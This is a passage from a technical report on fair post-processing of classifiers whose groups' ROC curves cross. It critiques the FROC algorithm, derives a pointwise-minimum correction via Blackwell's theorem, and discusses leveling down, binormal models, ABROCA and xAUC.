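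In the row for a threshold of 60, the two groups' points pass the algorithm's test even though their curves do not meet the definition. CutShift moves B's point from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.239, 0.578), which is within 0.05 of A's. But B's old and new points both lie on its original curve, so the move only lowers B's threshold and leaves the curve unchanged. At an FPR of 0.2, B still has a TPR of 0.5 and A has 0.567, a difference of 0.067.

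The discrepancy is larger if the user relaxes ε to 0.1. Every rhombus to the left of the crossing then meets B's curve, so the algorithm leaves no segment uncorrected. At a threshold of 70, it moves B from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.5). B now has the same TPR as A but twice the FPR, and the L1 distance between them is exactly 0.1. But at an FPR of 0.1, B's curve is still 0.2 below A's, so by the formal definition the correction has had no effect there.

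LeftShift can have a similar effect without any crossing. It gives the up group the down group's TPR at an FPR that is lower by ε. If the down curve has a slope of 5 at that point, as A's curve does at its left end, an ε of 0.05 puts the up curve 0.25 above the down curve.

Conversely, two curves can satisfy the definition at a point where a common threshold treats the groups very differently. In the earlier case where every score in B drops by 10, there is no difference under the definition at the crossing's FPR, but a common threshold of 55 leaves the groups an L1 distance of 0.30 apart. The algorithm corrects this by moving B along its own curve from (0.15, 0.40) to (0.233, 0.567), which is equivalent to lowering B's threshold.

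The algorithm's comparison is therefore more useful for a user who sets one threshold for everybody, and it matches Chen and Wu's condition. Chen and Wu measure a violation as half the L1 distance, so a limit of ε in FROC is a limit of ε/2 on their scale. The formal definition suits a user who sets thresholds separately for each group and wants to know what TPR each group can have at a given FPR. At a threshold of 70 with ε = 0.05, FROC's output fails both tests. The drop in B's scores makes the failure worse, because B then starts at (0.067, 0.2) and stays there, 0.33 away from A.

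### The published code

Vummintala and colleagues also list Python code in their appendix, and it departs from the pseudocode exactly where the running example fails. Wherever the up group's FPR is below 0.2, the code replaces the up point with a copy of the down point. This limit matches the range of low FPRs in which Vummintala and colleagues expected nobody to operate.

If the up curve is higher there, the up group can achieve the copied point, though the copy loses more AUC than necessary. In the running example, the copy puts B at (0.1, 0.5), which is above B's curve, so no post-processing of this score can achieve that point for B. A plot of the output would still show the groups' points matching exactly there.

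The problem appears when the user tries to build the classifier. A separate function in the listing computes the weights for mixing B's original decisions with random labels. At an FPR of 0.1, the original decisions have a TPR of 0.3 and random labels have a TPR of 0.1. Reaching a TPR of 0.5 would require a weight of 2 on the original decisions and −1 on the random labels. The function checks for negative weights and reports an error, so the user gets a corrected curve but no classifier that produces it.

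The listing also differs from the pseudocode in other ways. It leaves pairs of points alone if they are already within ε, which avoids the needless move at the crossing, provided the FPR is at least 0.2. It contains no LeftShift, so it does not always choose the corner with the smaller loss. The version in the paper's online repository is described as cleaned up and may behave differently. A user should check that the classifier's actual error rates on test data match the corrected curves, rather than rely on a plot of the curves alone.

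### Correcting each segment separately

For intersecting curves, the appendix suggests applying FROC separately to each segment between the intersections. In the running example, A would be "up" to the left of the crossing and B would be "up" to the right. At a threshold of 70, the algorithm would keep B at (0.1, 0.3) and move A. A's curve passes within 0.04 of B's point, so CutShift would move A from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.0625, 0.3125), which is within the permitted 0.05 of B's point. Group A would have a stricter threshold of about 81, and nobody's label would depend on chance.

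This removes the obstacle at that threshold, but the FROC paper does not prove that the combined result loses the least possible AUC. It also does not explain how to divide the sampled points into segments, which is not obvious when the groups reach the crossing at different thresholds. If B's scores are 10 points lower, a common threshold of 50 puts A at (0.3, 0.633), to the right of the crossing, and B at (0.2, 0.5), to the left of it. The pair belongs to neither segment, and each group's point lies in the segment where its own curve is lower. A complete method would need a rule for such pairs and a guarantee that lowering the threshold never reduces a group's rates where two segments join.

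## Theory for every threshold: lowering each group's curve where it is the higher one

To work on both sides of a crossing, a correction has to lower group A's curve at strict thresholds and group B's at lenient ones. If fairness means that the groups' TPRs differ by at most ε at each FPR, as in the formal definition of Equalized ROC, one formula does both without dividing the curves into segments. The derivation below is original to this report.

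### The two-sided formula

Write *R*ₐ(*x*) for the TPR of group *a* at an FPR of *x*. If a group's curve is not concave, use the upper edge of its hull instead. Write *M*(*x*) for the pointwise minimum, the lowest of these TPRs at *x*. The corrected TPR of group *a* is

min( *R*ₐ(*x*), *M*(*x*) + ε ).

A group keeps its own curve wherever that curve lies within ε of the lowest one. Everywhere else, post-processing lowers it to exactly ε above the lowest curve. The table shows this for the running example with ε = 0.05.

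| FPR | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.567 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.70 | 0.683 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Group A's curve changes only at FPRs between 0.025 and about 0.21, and group B's only between about 0.29 and 0.85. A's AUC falls from 0.715 to about 0.701, and B's from 0.765 to about 0.723.

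The result is fair because the groups' corrected TPRs differ by at most ε at every FPR *x*. Each corrected TPR is at least *M*(*x*), since both terms in the formula are, and at most *M*(*x*) + ε.

No other fair correction gives any group a higher curve at any point. Post-processing cannot lift a group above its hull, so group *a* can have at most *R*ₐ(*x*). The group with the lowest hull at *x* can therefore have at most *M*(*x*), and fairness then limits every other group to *M*(*x*) + ε. The formula gives each group the smaller of these two limits. All groups can reach their maximum at once, so nobody has to decide how they should share the loss. By contrast, in the linear programme for a single operating point, the slack could go to either group because their FPRs could differ too.

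The corrected curve also has a shape that post-processing can produce. The formula only takes minimums of curves and raises curves by constants, and both operations preserve concavity, so the corrected curve is concave whenever the input curves are. It never falls as the FPR rises, stays on or above the diagonal and inside the group's own hull, and ends at (1,1).

The argument holds whichever group is higher, however often the order changes and however many groups there are. With five groups, *M* is the lowest of the five curves at each point. If one of two curves is lower throughout, *M* is that curve and only the other curve moves, which is the case FROC was designed for.

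### Why one noisy score is enough

A mixture of thresholds can reach any single point on the corrected curve. But a lender who randomized separately at each threshold might approve an applicant at a strict threshold and refuse the same applicant at a more lenient one. To avoid this, the lender needs to draw one new score for each person, so that moving the threshold over these scores produces the whole corrected curve.

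A theorem David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s guarantees that such a score exists. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin review it in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2026), using the economist's term "experiment" for any signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. Here the state is a person's true outcome and the signal is the score. One experiment is more informative than another if it lets a decision maker do at least as well in every decision problem, whatever the losses from errors and the share of positives.

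Blackwell's theorem states that one score is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Garbling a score means adding noise by randomly relabeling its values, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the original value and not on the true outcome. Someone who sees only the better score can therefore simulate the worse one.

With only two possible states, it is enough to compare what the two signals allow when there are just two actions to choose from. For a score, the achievable (FPR, TPR) pairs are those in the group's ROC convex hull, plus their mirror image when the two labels are swapped. So if one concave ROC curve lies on or below another everywhere, a single garbling turns the higher curve into the lower one. The two-sided formula puts each group's corrected curve on or below its original curve, so by the theorem,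 a noisy version of the group's score has the corrected curve.

In the same theory, one experiment ranks above another only if, for every test based on the second, some test based on the first has no higher probability of either kind of error. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, call this a demanding condition. When two ROC curves cross, neither score meets it, so neither ranks above the other.

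In De Oliveira and colleagues' medical example, cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and fever in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. If both diseases are equally common, and a Covid treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, treating the patients who cough gives an average value of 8.5, and treating those without fever gives 6.5. For a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, fever is the better guide by the same margin.

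*The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) shows that, with two outcomes, two scores have a best common garbling even when neither ranks above the other. Its region is the overlap of the two scores' regions, and every other common garbling is a garbling of it. In order theory, it is the greatest lower bound of the two scores.

The upper edge of the overlap is the pointwise minimum, so the two-sided formula produces this score when ε = 0. Among all scores that give the two groups the same ROC curve, it has the highest AUC, and no other would serve a decision maker better, however they weigh false positives against false negatives.

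This works only with two outcomes. With three, such as no disease, early disease and late disease, comparing regions is not enough. Bertschinger and Rauh compare a signal that always rules out one wrong outcome with another that reveals the truth half the time and nothing otherwise. The first signal's region lies inside the second's, yet the first is better for someone who must name an outcome that is not the true one. They also prove that a unique best common garbling need not exist. The two-sided formula therefore has no simple counterpart for models with three or more outcomes.

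### The relabeling in the running example

For ε = 0, both groups' ROC curves must match the pointwise minimum, which runs through (0,0), (0.1,0.3), (0.25,0.6), (0.4,0.7) and (1,1). Each of its four straight pieces becomes one band of the new score, labelled m1 to m4 from highest to lowest. The width of a piece is the share of negatives that fall in its band, and the height is the share of positives.

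The remaining task is to find the probabilities with which each old band feeds the new ones. They have to be nonnegative, add up to 1 for each old band and produce the right totals. These conditions are linear, so standard software can find a solution for each group separately. One solution is:

| Old band | to m1 | to m2 | to m3 | to m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 7/13 | 6/13 | 0 | 0 |
| A, middle | 2/13 | 9/26 | 1/2 | 0 |
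| A, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, high | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, middle | 0 | 1/2 | 3/22 | 4/11 |
| B, low | 0 | 0 | 2/11 | 9/11 |

Out of every 100 positives in A, the high band holds 50 and the middle band 20, so m1 receives 50 × 7/13 + 20 × 2/13 = 30. Out of every 100 negatives it receives 10 × 7/13 + 30 × 2/13 = 10. Group B's high band already holds 30 positives and 10 negatives, and all of them go to m1. For m3, B supplies 60 × 3/22 + 10 × 2/11 = 10 positives and 30 × 3/22 + 60 × 2/11 = 15 negatives, while A supplies half of its middle band, which is also 10 and 15. The other bands work out in the same way, and the totals are identical in the two groups:

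| New band | Positives | Negatives | Point when the threshold is just below the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 30 | 10 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| m2 | 30 | 15 | (0.25, 0.60) |
| m3 | 10 | 15 | (0.4, 0.7) |
| m4 | 30 | 60 | (1, 1) |

The area under the shared curve is 0.015 + 0.0675 + 0.0975 + 0.51 = 0.69.

Each person gets a new band only once, so lowering the threshold never takes away an approval. The noise can still reverse the order of two people. A member of A from the high band ends up in a lower band than a member of A from the middle band with probability 6/13 × 2/13, or about 7%.

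The user can expose fewer people to chance by also using the scores within the middle bands. Members of B with scores from 55 to 70 can go to m2, while those from 40 to 55 go to m3 with probability 3/11 and to m4 otherwise. Members of A with scores from 40 to 55 can go to m3, while those from 55 to 70 go to m1 with probability 4/13 and to m2 otherwise. The totals stay the same. Chance now affects only members of A who score above 55 and members of B who score below 55. A threshold between m2 and m3 reproduces the crossing without randomness.

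Once the groups share this score, the user can apply one threshold to everybody. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that if a score satisfies equalized odds, any later processing of the score preserves equalized odds. The relabeling requires knowing each person's group, but the later steps do not. A vendor could therefore relabel the scores and pass on only the new bands, if the law allows the vendor to use group membership this way.

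When ε is above 0, the groups have different target curves, and each group needs its own relabeling. Blackwell's theorem applies to each in the same way.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula compares groups at the same FPR, but the FROC algorithm compares them at the same threshold. A user can make the two comparisons match by rescaling each group's new score so that every threshold gives the same FPR in all groups. The groups then differ at each threshold only in TPR, by at most ε, so their L1 distance is also at most ε.

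But this may not be the best way to meet the L1 condition. The segment-by-segment version of FROC, for instance, meets it at a threshold of 70 by moving A along its own curve, without lowering that curve. Finding the best way requires jointly choosing the groups' curves and the pairing of their points, a problem the proof above does not cover.

The formula also maximizes each group's own AUC, but this is different from the pooled AUC of the whole population, which also compares positives from one group with negatives from the other and so depends on how the two groups' scores line up. In the running example, with groups of equal size and the same band limits, the pooled AUC is 0.74. Ranking the six original bands by their ratio of positives to negatives would raise it to about 0.77, higher than either group's own AUC. The pooled AUC falls to 0.69 with the shared score for ε = 0, and to about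 0.71 with ε = 0.05 and scores aligned by FPR. A different alignment could raise it, but a common threshold would then give the groups different FPRs.

Calibration is a separate difficulty. A score of 0.75 is calibrated within a group if 75% of the group's members with that score are positives. If half of each group are positives, 0.75 is a calibrated score for m1 in both groups, since 30 of the 40 people in it from each group are positives. If 20% of B's members are positives instead, the share of positives in m1 is 75% for A but about 43% for B. In m4 it is 33% for A and 11% for B. A loan officer who reads either band as a single probability of repayment for both groups will be wrong about at least one of them.

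Users who care more about labels being equally reliable across groups than about equal error rates need a different correction. Benger and Ligett start from scores that are calibrated in each group and look for decisions that satisfy predictive parity and also make negative labels equally reliable across groups. They too search the overlap of the groups' reachable regions, but their axes are the share of actual positives among people labeled positive and the share among people labeled negative. A single threshold generally fails their condition, even if the scores are the true probabilities. Their method can also pick the solution closest to equalized odds, but only for one decision rule, not for every threshold.

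Finally, users have to estimate the curves from samples. Suppose that both groups truly have a TPR of 0.60 at some FPR, and that the user estimates each from 100 positives. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, and the lower of the two will on average be about 0.03 too low. The minimum of the estimated curves is therefore biased downwards, most of all near a crossing, where the true curves are close together. The relabeling probabilities are also computed from these estimates, so the groups' curves will not match exactly on new data, and the data cannot support an ε smaller than the sampling error.

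### Correcting only the range in use

A lender who never tolerates an FPR above 0.2 gains nothing from equal curves at 0.4. With ε = 0.05, this lender needs to lower only A's curve, so B keeps its AUC of 0.765. A user who works only at FPRs above 0.3 needs to lower only B's curve. If the whole range in use lies on one side of the crossing, a one-sided correction is enough, as long as it lowers the curve that is higher there.

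Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, argue for limiting the range for a related reason. They consider equality at all thresholds too restrictive because it will often ruin the score's ability to rank people. Their example is a bank that does not yet know its exact threshold but knows it wants few defaults.

They add that equal AUCs guarantee only that continuous curves meet somewhere. In their illustration, the bank's score satisfies one of the AUC criteria in use, yet a threshold of 0.85 rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. A threshold of 0.72 makes the two rates equal, but it also accepts about 25% of the applicants who would default, which the bank may not be able to afford.

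Vogel and colleagues build their constraint into training by maximising the AUC minus penalties for differences between the groups' score distributions at a few chosen points. They prove that if the distributions have no very flat or very steep parts, small differences at these points imply small differences between the points, plus an error proportional to the largest gap between neighbouring points. A few constraints can therefore limit the differences across a whole interval.

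They tested this with small neural networks on two standard datasets. COMPAS contains records of defendants whom a Florida county scored for their risk of reoffending, and Adult contains census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. On both, penalties at 1/8 and 1/4 nearly equalized the groups' distributions over the whole interval from 0 to 1/4. AUC fell slightly on COMPAS and more noticeably on Adult. Constraining only the AUCs did worse among the top scores, the scores that mattered. On Adult, it removed men's overall advantage but introduced a small bias against them in that range.

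These experiments show that enforcing fairness over a limited range can reduce performance much less than enforcing it everywhere, and the same logic applies to the two-sided formula. However, they concern training, so they do not measure the performance loss from a range-limited post-processing correction. The fairness guarantee also no longer applies if the bank later moves its threshold outside the range.

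### Retraining the model or realigning its scores

Retraining can produce a different model, possibly with a higher pointwise minimum. Chen and Wu's threshold-invariant training also aims for fairness at every threshold, with the practical advantage that the finished model does not need group membership as an input.

On COMPAS, their equalized-odds penalty lowered accuracy from 68.4% for an unconstrained logistic regression to about 63% for all the models they tried, a level they chose to match an earlier method. Their fairness measure, half the L1 distance between the groups' points, was 0.188 for the unconstrained model and between 0.096 and 0.137 for theirs. As the threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.7, this measure varied by 0.123 for the unconstrained model, 0.154 for the earlier method and between 0.040 and 0.109 for theirs. The training made the gap steadier across thresholds, but a considerable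 gap remained. These were simple models on one dataset, so the results are weak evidence of how a modern network would fare.

In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) adjust the scores without retraining the model. They use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement, to compute a compromise between the two groups' score distributions. They then move each score part or all of the way towards its counterpart in the compromise. If the scores move all the way, the groups have the same share of positive labels at every threshold. To equalize other rates, the method searches for the best partial move, and they prove that any local minimum of this search is also the global minimum.

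On census income data with race as the protected attribute, the average TPR gap over all thresholds fell from 0.219 to 0.025, and the worst gap from 0.430 to 0.068. The AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.816. With sex as the attribute, the worst TPR gap fell from 0.114 to 0.042. But on the paper's measure of equalized odds for the same task, the average gap barely changed, from 0.035 to 0.032, and the worst gap rose slightly, from 0.077 to 0.079.

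Like the histogram matching that Chen and Wu mention, this repair leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged. It can equalize either TPRs or FPRs at every threshold, even if the curves cross, but it cannot equalize both away from the crossing.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe the measure of equalized odds in these experiments as the sum of the false negative rate and the FPR. This sum can also hide differences between groups. If A is at (0.1, 0.5) and B is at (0.3, 0.7), the sum is 0.6 for both, although both rates differ by 0.2.

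A realignment of this kind is therefore the better choice for a user who needs only equal opportunity, because it involves no randomization and lowers no group's curve. When the curves cross, equalized odds requires either randomization or a new model.

### Better data for the group that is behind

Under the two-sided formula, better data helps most when it improves the group that is behind. The leading group's corrected TPR is *M*(*x*) + ε, so every gain for the group that is behind also raises the limit for the others. Suppose that better data lifts B's TPR from 0.3 to 0.4 at an FPR of 0.1. With ε = 0.05, A's corrected TPR then rises from 0.35 to 0.45, so both groups gain 0.1. Lifting A's original TPR from 0.5 to 0.6 at the same point would change nothing after the correction. At an FPR of 0.4, A is the group that is behind, so money for better data is better spent on A.

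Whether new data can produce such a gain depends on why the group's curve is lower. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, distinguish limits in the data from faults of the model. They use Blackwell's results to estimate the best accuracy any classifier could achieve under given fairness constraints, and attribute the gap between a real model's accuracy and this limit to the model.

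If one group has many more missing entries, collecting the missing information helps more than choosing a more complex model. If the model's form does not suit a group, more records of the same kind will not close the gap. On standard tabular datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, the best existing methods already came close to the limit, but they were much less effective when groups had different patterns of missing values.

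Repeating the same measurement does not stop the curves from crossing in the running example, although Mu and colleagues show that two experiments that are unranked after one observation can become ranked after many independent ones. A score in the high band is 5 times as common among A's positives as among its negatives, but only 3 times as common among B's. For a run of *n* independent high scores, these ratios become 5ⁿ and 3ⁿ, so A's curve still starts out steeper. A low score is 6 times as common among B's negatives as among its positives, but only twice as common among A's, so B's curve remains higher near (1,1). Both curves rise with more readings, but they cross for every *n*. At strict thresholds, B needs a new kind of information that picks out its clearest positives.

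### The leveling-down objection

At an FPR of 0.1, the two-sided correction with ε = 0.05 lowers A's TPR from 0.5 to 0.35 and leaves B's at 0.3. Creditworthy members of A lose loans, and no additional member of B gets one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes such leveling down across the field, a term it also applies to methods that make every group worse off. The paper attributes leveling down to measures that depend only on how performance is distributed between groups, and calls the result "strict egalitarianism by default". It argues that this defeats the field's purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups, and that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis that could justify leveling down in practice.

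The objection applies fully to the two-sided formula because the correction leaves the lowest curve, *M*, unchanged. Someone who judges a policy by how the worst-off group fares at each FPR would therefore see losses but no benefit.

One could reply that when the curves cross, the two groups share the loss. A one-sided correction lowers only one group's curve, whereas here the correction lowers A's curve at strict thresholds and B's at lenient ones, so both groups' AUCs fall. This reply has some force if the user moves along the whole curve, or if many lenders with different thresholds use the same score. It has little force for a creditworthy member of A if every lender is strict, because that person is worse off while B's matching loss occurs only at thresholds that nobody uses. A loss for both groups is also not obviously better than a loss for one.

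A better reply applies when the number of positive labels is fixed. Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default, and the lender has money for 100 loans. With a threshold between the high and middle bands, A gets 60 loans and B gets 40. Under the shared score for ε = 0, band m1 accounts for only 80 loans, so the lender can offer 20 more in m2, 10 to each group. The TPR is then about 0.37 in both groups, which is a real gain for B, up from 0.30, and a loss for A, down from 0.50.

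The gain comes with a drop in loans to people who would repay, from 80 to about 73. This is a redistribution rather than a pure loss, and a lender or a legislator can defend or reject it on its merits. The same reasoning applies to university places and job interviews.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes judging fairness by harms instead, and the harm of a lower TPR varies widely between uses. In disease screening, there is often no fixed number of positive labels, and missing a case in A doesn't help patients in B. Such a hospital has good reason to leave both curves as they are, choose its threshold with the weaker group in mind and work on raising the lower curve. The correction is easier to justify for a lender with fixed funds, and a larger ε or a narrower range reduces the loss in TPR.

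## Statistical models and simulations: why curves cross and when a crossing is noise

The curves in the running example cross because of the numbers in its table. Real curves can cross for ordinary reasons, such as one group having a wider mix of mild and severe cases. Estimated curves can also cross by chance when the sample is small, and a correction fitted to such a crossing needlessly lowers one group's curve.

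### The binormal model

The binormal model assumes that the scores of positives and the scores of negatives each follow a normal distribution, or would do so after a rescaling that keeps everybody in the same order. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, use it to simulate radiologists' ratings and note that it fits real ROC curves robustly. It gives each group the curve

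TPR = Φ(*a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(FPR)).

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The two parameters describe the scores:

- *a* = (mean of the positives − mean of the negatives) / standard deviation of the positives
- *b* = standard deviation of the negatives / standard deviation of the positives

A larger *a* means better separation and a higher curve. The shape depends on *b*. If *b* is below 1, the positives are more spread out than the negatives. Some positives then score far above nearly all negatives, so the curve rises steeply at first. Other positives score low, so the curve approaches the top slowly. If *b* is above 1, the curve starts less steeply and reaches the top sooner. Hillis and colleagues report that diseased patients usually have more variable test results, which corresponds to *b* below 1. The AUC is Φ(*a* / √(1 + *b*²)).

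Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the curve's equation gives Φ⁻¹(TPR) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(FPR), which is a straight line with slope *b*. Two lines with different slopes meet exactly once, so two groups with different values of *b* have exactly one crossing, at

Φ⁻¹(FPR) = (*a*₀ − *a*₁) / (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

Under this model, two groups' ROC curves cross unless the groups have exactly the same *b*. Nearly every pair of groups therefore has a crossing, but it matters only if it is near the thresholds in use.

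Suppose group C has *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.8, and group D has *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 1.2. Their AUCs are about 0.83 and 0.90, so D looks clearly better served. The curves cross at Φ⁻¹(FPR) = −0.8/0.4 = −2, an FPR of about 2.3%.

| FPR | TPR of C | TPR of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 25% | 21% |
| 2.3% | 34% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% | 68% |
| 20% | 70% | 84% |

A fraud team that can tolerate only one false alarm per 100 honest customers would catch a smaller share of D's fraud cases than of C's, even though D's AUC is much higher.

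### What makes the spreads differ

One cause of crossing is a difference in the mix of mild and severe cases. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among negatives and within each severity level, and that negatives average 0 in both groups. In one group, half of the positives have severe disease and average 3, and half have mild disease and average 0.5. In the other, all positives have moderate disease and average 1.5. At an FPR of 1%, the model finds 39% of the positives in the mixed group and 20% in the moderate group. At an FPR of 30%, it finds 74% in the mixed group and 84% in the moderate group. The running example has the same structure, with A's positives mostly in the high and low bands and B's mostly in the middle.

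The effect of measurement noise is less obvious because it depends on whose scores are noisy. Suppose that positives score 2 points higher than negatives on average in both groups. In one group, positives and negatives both have a standard deviation of 1. In the other, noise raises the standard deviation of the positives to 1.5, which could happen if very ill patients cannot hold still for a scan. The curves cross at an FPR of 2.3%. Below that, the noisy group has the higher TPR (41% against 37% at an FPR of 1%) because noise pushes some of its positives to extreme scores. At an FPR of 20%, its TPR is lower (78% against 88%).

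If two groups differ only in that one group's scores have extra noise, and the noise affects positives and negatives alike, their ROC hulls cannot cross. The noisy score is a garbling of the clean one, so by Blackwell's theorem the noisy group's hull lies inside the clean group's. The binormal curves themselves can still cross. Suppose the clean group's scores have standard deviations of 1.5 for positives and 1 for negatives, with means 2 points apart, and the second group's scores are the same except for added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The curves then cross at an FPR of 97%. At an FPR of 99%, the noisy group appears to do better, with a TPR of 99.83% against 99.80%.

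This happens because a binormal curve with *b* below 1 has a "hook" near the top right corner, where it sags and then dips below the diagonal. (With *b* above 1, the hook is at the bottom left.) Mixing thresholds fills in the sag. At an FPR of 99%, it raises the clean group's TPR to 99.86% and the noisy group's to 99.84%, so the crossing disappears when the user takes the hulls. Hillis and colleagues cite earlier work in which curves fitted to reliable data had no hooks, which suggests that real scores do not have them. A crossing that exists only in the hook of a fitted curve is therefore probably a product of the formula. The crossing between C and D remains after taking the hulls, because both curves are concave there.

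Label errors can make ROC curves appear to cross when the true curves do not. Suppose one group has *a* = 2 and another has *a* = 1.5, both with *b* = 1, so the first group's curve is higher everywhere. Suppose also that 5% of the first group's recorded negatives are undiagnosed positives. At strict thresholds, these people make up most of the group's apparent false positives. At a recorded FPR of 1%, the first group's TPR appears to be 17%, below the second group's 20%, although it is 37% at a true FPR of 1%. At a recorded FPR of 20%, the first group's TPR is higher again, at 85% against 74%.

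More data of the same kind would only make this false crossing look more certain. A two-sided correction would lower the second group's curve at strict thresholds to match a disadvantage that the first group does not have. It is therefore worth checking a sample of the highest-scoring "false positives" by hand before correcting a crossing.

### What ABROCA adds to AUC

*Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) proposes ABROCA to compare how well dropout models work for male and female students. Schools and course providers use one such model for many interventions, each with its own threshold, so checking equalized odds at a single threshold would leave out most of the intended uses. ABROCA is the total area between the two groups' ROC curves. It counts area as positive whichever curve is higher, so differences don't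 cancel when the curves cross, as they do when AUCs are subtracted.

In the running example, the area between the curves is 0.025 to the left of the crossing, where A's curve is higher, and 0.075 to the right, where B's is higher. The AUC gap is 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.05, while the ABROCA is 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.10. The two measures are equal when the curves don't cross, but when they cross once, ABROCA exceeds the AUC gap by twice the smaller of the two areas.

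ABROCA also determines how much a full correction costs. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus the difference between them. Applying this to the two TPRs at every FPR and adding up the areas gives

AUC of the pointwise minimum = (AUC of A + AUC of B − ABROCA) / 2.

In the example, this is (0.715 + 0.765 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.69, the same area found earlier by adding up segments. So if the curves are concave, ABROCA is the total AUC the two groups lose when post-processing makes their curves identical. Here A loses 0.025 and B loses 0.075.

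When computed over the whole range, however, ABROCA can miss a crossing at strict thresholds almost as badly as AUC does. C and D have an AUC gap of 0.074 and an ABROCA of about 0.076. C is ahead on only 2.3% of the horizontal axis, so that region adds very little to ABROCA, even though C's TPR there averages about three percentage points more than D's. Gardner and colleagues mention the remedy of calculating the area only over the range the user cares about.

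### xAUC and the position of the scores

ABROCA compares TPRs at the same FPR, as the formal definition of Equalized ROC does, although Gardner and colleagues describe it as a comparison across all thresholds. It therefore stays at 0.10 if every score in group B drops by 10 points.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposed xAUC, a measure that does register such shifts. It is the probability that a random positive from one group outscores a random negative from the other. In the running example, the two xAUCs initially equal the groups' ordinary AUCs because both groups' negatives have the same scores. After B's scores drop, the probability that A's positives outscore B's negatives rises from 71.5% to 80%, and the probability that B's positives outscore A's negatives falls from 76.5% to 66.5%.

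Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with non-reoffending as the positive class. The AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701), which taken alone would suggest that the score worked better for Black defendants. But the score ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than white defendants who did in only 60% of pairs, while it ranked white defendants who did not reoffend as safer than Black defendants who did in 81% of pairs.

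A gap in xAUC is weak evidence of whether the ROC curves cross. Kallus and Zhou nearly removed the gap by rescaling one group's scores without changing their order, which left both groups' ROC curves unchanged. On COMPAS, this brought the two xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered the overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. An auditor therefore needs xAUC to check whether one group's scores are too low, and the ROC curves to check whether the score ranks one group less well in some range.

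### How large ABROCA gets by chance

When two groups have identical ROC curves, their true ABROCA is zero, and sampling error can only push the estimate upwards because an area cannot be negative. The estimated curves also tend to cross, since each varies around the same true curve. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* uses simulations to measure how much area this sampling error creates. The simulations draw normally distributed scores for two equally large groups with a true AUC of 0.8, fit a logistic regression to 80% of the cases and calculate ABROCA on the other 20%, with 1,000 repetitions per setting.

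The true ABROCA was 0, but the median estimate was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 test cases, the middle 95% of estimates started at 0.03. A researcher who mistook that range for a confidence interval would conclude that the model was biased, because the range excludes 0. The running example's ABROCA of 0.10 would not be unusual in a test set of 100 people. Estimates were higher when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, and highest when both imbalances were present.

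Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, turned this into a significance test. None of the standard distributions he tried described chance values of ABROCA well, so he generated a distribution by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating ABROCA each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled results that exceed the observed one.

He then simulated how often the test detects a true difference. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between the groups, it reached the conventional 80% detection rate only if the AUCs differed by at least 0.1. A difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 cases. If 90% of the cases belonged to one group or had the same outcome, the test usually missed even a difference of 0.1 with 2,000 cases. Held-out sets in education research rarely exceed that size, so a finding of "no significant bias" in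 this literature is weak evidence that the curves match.

Both sets of simulations give positives and negatives the same standard deviation, so *b* is 1 in every group and the true curves never cross. They therefore show how often noise produces an apparent crossing, but not how often the test would detect a real one. The test should detect real crossings more often than the AUC gap suggests, because a crossing makes ABROCA larger for a given gap. The simulations also don't show how precisely one can locate a crossing from a sample, which Borchers and Baker leave to future research.

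### Tests for curves that may cross

The help page *Compare two ROC curves* for pROC, a widely used R package, lists several tests. In most cases the default is DeLong's test, which compares only AUCs and so cannot detect a crossing that leaves the two AUCs equal, however large the sample.

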